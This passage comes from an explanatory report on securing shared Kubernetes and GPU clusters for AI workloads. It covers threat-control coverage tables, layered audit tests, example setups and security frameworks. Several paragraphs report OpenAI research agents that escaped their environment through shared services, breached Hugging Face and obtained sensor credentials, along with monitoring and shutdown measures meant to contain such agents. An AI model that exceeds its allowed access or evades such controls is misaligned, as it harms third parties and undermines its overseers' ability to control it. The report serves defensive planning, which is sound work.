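| Network | Only approved destinations, including through shared services and private links; no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk workloads beyond a controlled cache |
| Isolation | Virtual machines for untrusted code, with separate network limits at the sandbox and the cluster |
| Shared services | Isolating, restricting or replacing any service these workloads can still reach |
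| Testing | Using its own models to look for flaws and check whether controls still work |
| Monitoring | The same basic logging across research systems, more sensors on nodes, decoys, and automatic tests of the controls |
| Response | Tools to stop evaluations by workload, agent type or task |

The controls on shared services matter most, because the agents reached the internet through those services. OpenAI also reports that it removed the package service from this research environment.

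Some of these measures were unfinished when OpenAI published its report. OpenAI lists them under "Changes made," but writes that it is still developing the testing tools and the fast shutdown, and that more autonomous red-teaming, in which its models would attack its own systems to find weaknesses, is "underway." An operator comparing platforms should ask which controls are running now and for which workloads.

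The evidence that the changes work comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings about the incident and help identify improvements, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed how the agents behaved. OpenAI's report gives no results from an outside test of the new controls. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it expanded that monitoring after studying this attack, so detecting the same attack is an easier test than detecting a new one.

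## Matching controls to threats and checking for gaps

Several of Hugging Face's controls worked as designed in July 2026 and still did not stop the agents. The VPN, for instance, accepted 181 outside machines because their key was valid. An operator can look for mismatches like this before an attack by making a table with threats as rows and controls as columns.

### The coverage table

The rows below are the eight threats from the original list, with container escape split into two rows because different controls stop the two kinds. P means a control prevents the usual form of the threat, and p means it prevents only some forms. D means it can detect the threat, L means it limits the damage, and a dash means it does nothing useful.

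| Threat | Network | Host isolation | GPU isolation | Permissions | Software checks | Monitoring | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed service | P | L | – | L | p | D | L |
| Stolen credential | L | – | – | L | – | D | L |
| Container escape through a kernel flaw | L | P | – | – | p | D | L |
| Container escape through a privileged pod | L | – | – | P | – | D | L |
| GPU leakage | – | – | P | – | p | – | – |
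| Malicious package or model file | L | L | – | L | p | D | L |
| Tampered data or weights | – | – | p | P | D | D | L |
| Insider misuse | L | – | – | p | – | D | L |
| Misbehaving agent | L | L | – | L | p | D | L |

The host column assumes that untrusted code runs in a microVM or virtual machine. An operator who uses only hardened containers should change the P in the kernel-flaw row to p. The GPU column assumes MIG or whole GPUs, without confidential computing.

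Permissions don't prevent a kernel exploit because Kubernetes checks them when a request reaches the API server. The exploit makes system calls on its own node, without sending a request to the API server. If the attacker then uses a token found on the node, that step belongs in the row for stolen credentials, where narrow permissions help.

MIG doesn't protect against a stolen token, because a thief can send the token to the API server from a laptop and copy the weights from storage without using the GPU. A microVM doesn't help either, because the token is inside it.

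Monitoring is marked with a dash against GPU leakage because the spying program does only ordinary work on its own share of the chip. Recovery is also marked with a dash because nobody can take back a copied model.

Software checks are marked D for tampering because a digest or signature shows whether a file has changed since someone approved it. Google Cloud recommends an open-source scanner that compares a model's internal activity with a baseline to find changes made after training. The comparison works only if the baseline came from a clean copy.

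*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) gives a similar table for AI agents that manage Kubernetes clusters. It matches ten threats to eight layers, seven technical and one for human approval and budgets, and at least two layers address each threat. It has no column for GPUs, so an operator whose platform shares them would need to add one. The marks in both tables are judgements, not measurements, and an operator should change any that don't fit the platform.

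### Reading the table for gaps

A threat with one preventive control and no detection is a gap, because nobody will know when the control fails. GPU leakage is the clearest case. Patches fix only known flaws, and no available sensor would reveal the rest. The operator can strengthen isolation, the one good control, by giving the most sensitive tenants whole nodes, and openly accept the risk for everyone else.

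Other gaps appear only when the operator writes down what each control depends on. The kernel-flaw row has five marks and looks well covered. On a cluster with hardened containers, ordinary network policies and a sensor on each node, it looks like this:

| Control | Depends on | Once the attacker controls the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Network policy | The node's kernel | Fails |
| Container isolation | The node's kernel | Has already failed |
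| Patching | The update system | Too late |
| Sensor on the node | The node's kernel | Fails |
| Rebuilding the node | A clean image stored elsewhere | Still works, if someone notices the attack |

Three of the five controls fail together, including the only one that could detect the attack. A firewall outside the node and logs from other machines would fill the gap. The firewall's rules have to change as pods move between machines, and updating them by hand is tedious. *Enabling Adversarial Robustness in AI Models through Kubeflow MLOps* (Bouras, Korontanis and colleagues, 2026) describes GrassHopper, a research system that updates such rules automatically. In tests, it reduced the network attack surface between virtual machines by 78% to 99%.

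The operator should then go through the table again and ask who can change each control. If one administrator account can edit the network policies, roles, admission rules and log storage, anyone who steals it can disable most of the controls in the table. Adding more controls under that account can't make total failure less likely than the theft of the account, as the earlier calculation of shared causes showed. Moving the logs and backups to a cloud account with different administrators gives more protection than adding another tool.

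### An audit in order

A simple attack test usually exercises only the outermost control, because that control stops the attack before it reaches the others. Podala Narasimha proposes testing each control with the layers outside it switched off, to confirm that it prevents the harm on its own. He reports no results, but the method suits a cluster well. The auditor should use spare nodes, test accounts and dummy models, and work from the outside in.

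| Layer | Test | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Network edge | Scan the organisation's addresses from outside | Every service that answers is on the inventory and requires a login, or is public on purpose |
| Internal network | Remove the network policy from a test namespace, then try to reach another tenant's nodes and an unlisted website | A firewall outside the node blocks both |
| Host isolation | Request pods with each forbidden setting, then give a tester root on an empty node | The API server refuses every pod, and root on the node gives no access to another tenant's data |
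| GPU isolation | Write a pattern to GPU memory from one account, then assign the GPU to another | The second account finds no trace, and the ECC mode, MIG mode and firmware match the approved list |
| Permissions | Give a tester an ordinary researcher's login and two days to get another team's dummy model | The tester fails, and only expected accounts can read Secrets or change roles |
| Software checks | Submit an unsigned image, a model that needs remote code and a package released that day | The platform refuses all three, and no node has missed its patch deadline |
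| Monitoring | Compare the auditor's diary of the earlier tests with the alerts | Every test that should have raised an alert did, and it reached a person in the agreed time |
| Recovery | Revoke one node's credentials, rebuild it and resume a job from a backup | The old credentials fail, and the job resumes within the agreed time |

The root test on an empty node is probably the most useful, because it shows what an attacker could reach after escaping a container. The tester should also try the workloads' service accounts, which gave Hugging Face's attackers more access than the node's own credentials did.

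An open dashboard or a public kubelet needs fixing the same day, before the audit continues. Most other failures can wait until the list of failures is complete, so that the operator can fix a shared cause once instead of patching each one separately.

The US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA recommend something similar for AI agents. On 16 October 2026, they published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. Before restarting an agent, operators should check that monitors, logging, egress allowlists and shutdown mechanisms work, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also suggest attacking the controls with AI systems, but only where an agent that exceeds its instructions could not harm critical systems.

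### A ten-person team on one rented cluster

Suppose ten researchers rent a Kubernetes cluster and trust each other, but use packages and models from the internet. Two of them administer it alongside their research, and nobody is on duty at night. The group should worry most about outsiders who scan for open services, attackers who obtain a leaked key, and people who publish malicious packages.

The team should start by taking every service off the public internet and requiring a login. Next they should give each person a separate account, replace stored cloud keys with short-lived credentials and block access to the metadata service. Then they should add a default-deny network policy and an egress allowlist, and apply the Restricted pod security level. All of these use features of Kubernetes or the cloud, so the team has few new programs to maintain.

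Either administrator's account could delete everything the team has, so the team should keep a second copy of the weights and the logs in a different cloud account with its own login.

An egress speed limit is a poor fit for this team because nobody watches the traffic at weekends. At 10 megabits per second, a thief could send 270 gigabytes in 60 hours, nearly two copies of a 140-gigabyte model. A daily cap that blocks further transfers would work better. At 5 gigabytes a day, the same thief would get about 15 gigabytes over three calendar days.

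The team can leave out MIG between colleagues, microVMs for their ordinary jobs, confidential computing, a separate policy engine and a sensor on every node. It should keep the Kubernetes audit log, the cloud's record of who reads the weights, and one decoy Secret. If someone wants to test an agent on hacking tasks, the team should rent a separate cluster for those tests.

The team also depends on a cloud provider whose systems it can't inspect. Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* warns that newer AI cloud companies may lack the mature security operations of the largest providers, and that cloud providers don't always disclose flaws they can fix without the customer's help. The team should ask whether other customers share its nodes and control plane, then run its own tests of its network policy.

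### A provider that sells GPUs to strangers

A provider that rents GPUs to anyone with a payment card has to assume that some customers are attackers with root access to whatever they rent. GPU leakage is therefore one of its main threats, though it is a minor concern for the ten-person team.

The provider should first give each customer whole GPUs in a virtual machine, or whole nodes, so that no two customers share a kernel. It should then block customers from networks they are not supposed to see, including those for management controllers and storage, and the default InfiniBand partition. It should give each customer who rents Kubernetes a separate control plane. Before a machine goes to its next customer, the provider has to clear its memory, reset ECC and MIG, and check its firmware.

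Patching the hypervisor is urgent here, because every customer has the root access that an attack like Januscape needs. For companies that serve models to many customers, Google Cloud adds a limit on each tenant's request rate and a separate encryption key for each tenant's data.

This provider may leave its customers to check their own packages and model files, and to enforce pod settings inside a cluster that one customer has to itself. It should state this division of work in writing. It must still check its own images and drivers, and require a second person before its staff log in to a machine with a customer's weights on it.

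The best test is to open two customer accounts and attack one from the other. The provider should include shared dashboards, since Nanos and colleagues reached other tenants' records through one.

### Whether extra layers make a platform less safe

One objection to this audit is that every row adds software, much of it privileged. Tenants used Kyverno's permissions to read data they could not read themselves, NVIDIAScape gave attackers root through a GPU toolkit, and strangers could crash DCGM Exporter. A platform without these tools would have avoided all three flaws. Podala Narasimha partly agrees, writing that isolation software and policy engines become part of what an operator has to trust. He also warns that policies spread across many tools can become inconsistent over time.

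Only Kyverno, however, is strictly a security layer. Operators would install NVIDIA's toolkit and exporter for ordinary work anyway, so the flaws in them are a reason to put barriers around that software. But Kyverno is not an isolated case. Security sensors also run with high privileges, and OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's sensors in July.

Whether a layer is worth adding depends on how safe the platform already is. Suppose a new layer stops nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, but each year has a 0.5% chance of a flaw that gives an attacker control of the whole platform.

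| Yearly chance of compromise without the layer | With the layer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 0.55% |

The layer clearly helps on the weakest platform and is slightly harmful on the strongest, with a break-even point of about 0.56%. Most platforms are probably well above that, since researchers keep finding so many exposed services and broad credentials.

This reply is limited because nobody knows the real figures. The 0.5% could be much too low for a program that runs as root on every node, and too high for one that can only read a few settings. The calculation also leaves out the administrators' time, which is scarce in a ten-person team, and a policy engine they don't keep up to date may be worse than none.

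Operators can avoid much of the problem by preferring controls that remove something, such as a public address, an unused permission or a stored key, because these add no code. Built-in admission rules add less code than a separate engine. If a layer makes no difference in a bypass test, the operator should fix it or uninstall it.

### What the published frameworks cover

Several organisations publish lists that an operator could use instead of starting from a blank table. The oldest is *Application container security guide* (Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, 2017), known as NIST SP 800-190. NIST says the guide's countermeasures cover hardware, the host operating system, the container runtime, images, registries and the orchestrator (software such as Kubernetes).

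MITRE's ATLAS is a public catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue for conventional intrusions, which includes container escapes and stolen credentials. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* concentrates on one asset, the model's weights. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 kinds of attack and defines five security levels, ranging from stopping opportunistic criminals to stopping the best-resourced states.

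| Framework | Most useful for | What a shared GPU platform has to add |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-190 | Container and host settings | GPU sharing, model files |
| NIST's overlays for AI | Choosing controls from NIST's general catalogue | GPU sharing, tests for particular tools |
| MITRE ATLAS | Finding missing threats | Configuration, and the ordinary intrusions in ATT&CK |
| RAND's security levels | Deciding how strong an attacker to plan for | Stolen computing time, altered results |

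SP 800-190 lists the shared kernel among its host risks, and its treatment of that risk is still sound, but the document predates MIG. NIST has no plans to update it, according to *Understanding NIST's Latest Updates on Container Image Security*, an undated page from Chainguard, a company that sells container images.

NIST's work on AI is newer and unfinished. NIST is developing overlays, each of which adapts SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to one kind of system. *COSAiS Use Cases* lists five overlays, covering generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the US fiscal year that began in October 2025. In January, NIST (2026) postponed the first drafts to between April and June and planned to finish the series in 2027.

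NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), still listed the January outline as its newest document after an update on 20 October. The update renamed the project because an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

The outline covers predictive AI, with equipment maintenance and screening job applicants as examples. NIST assumes that the organisation already has NIST's standard controls for moderate-impact systems, so a small team can't use the overlay as a starting point. The candidate controls include process isolation, system partitioning and preventing data theft, but none is specific to GPUs.

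Operators of training clusters may find a different overlay more useful. In May, NIST (2026) published the final version of its overlay for high-performance computing, which adapts 60 controls and includes AI training among the uses of these systems.

The October practices for AI agents are more specific. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they call for narrow permissions, single-use infrastructure and strict allowlists, and for operators to expect agents to find misconfigurations. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices cover monitoring of the model, the software that runs it, the host and the network, but leave out identities and tokens. He sells security services, but the earlier example of a stolen token supports his objection, because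 the node's sensor could not follow the token to another machine. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on incident response for AI and is examining how logging should change.

A later RAND report applies the approach of RAND's security levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. These are harder to contain because they are spread across code, documents and people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of more than 50 participants working on the highest of RAND's levels.

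Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first revision of a standard for that level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. It concentrates on measures that take years to plan, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware. Those decisions matter to a company building a data centre for its most advanced models, but the ten-person team should plan for a much weaker attacker and spend its first week on open services and stored keys.
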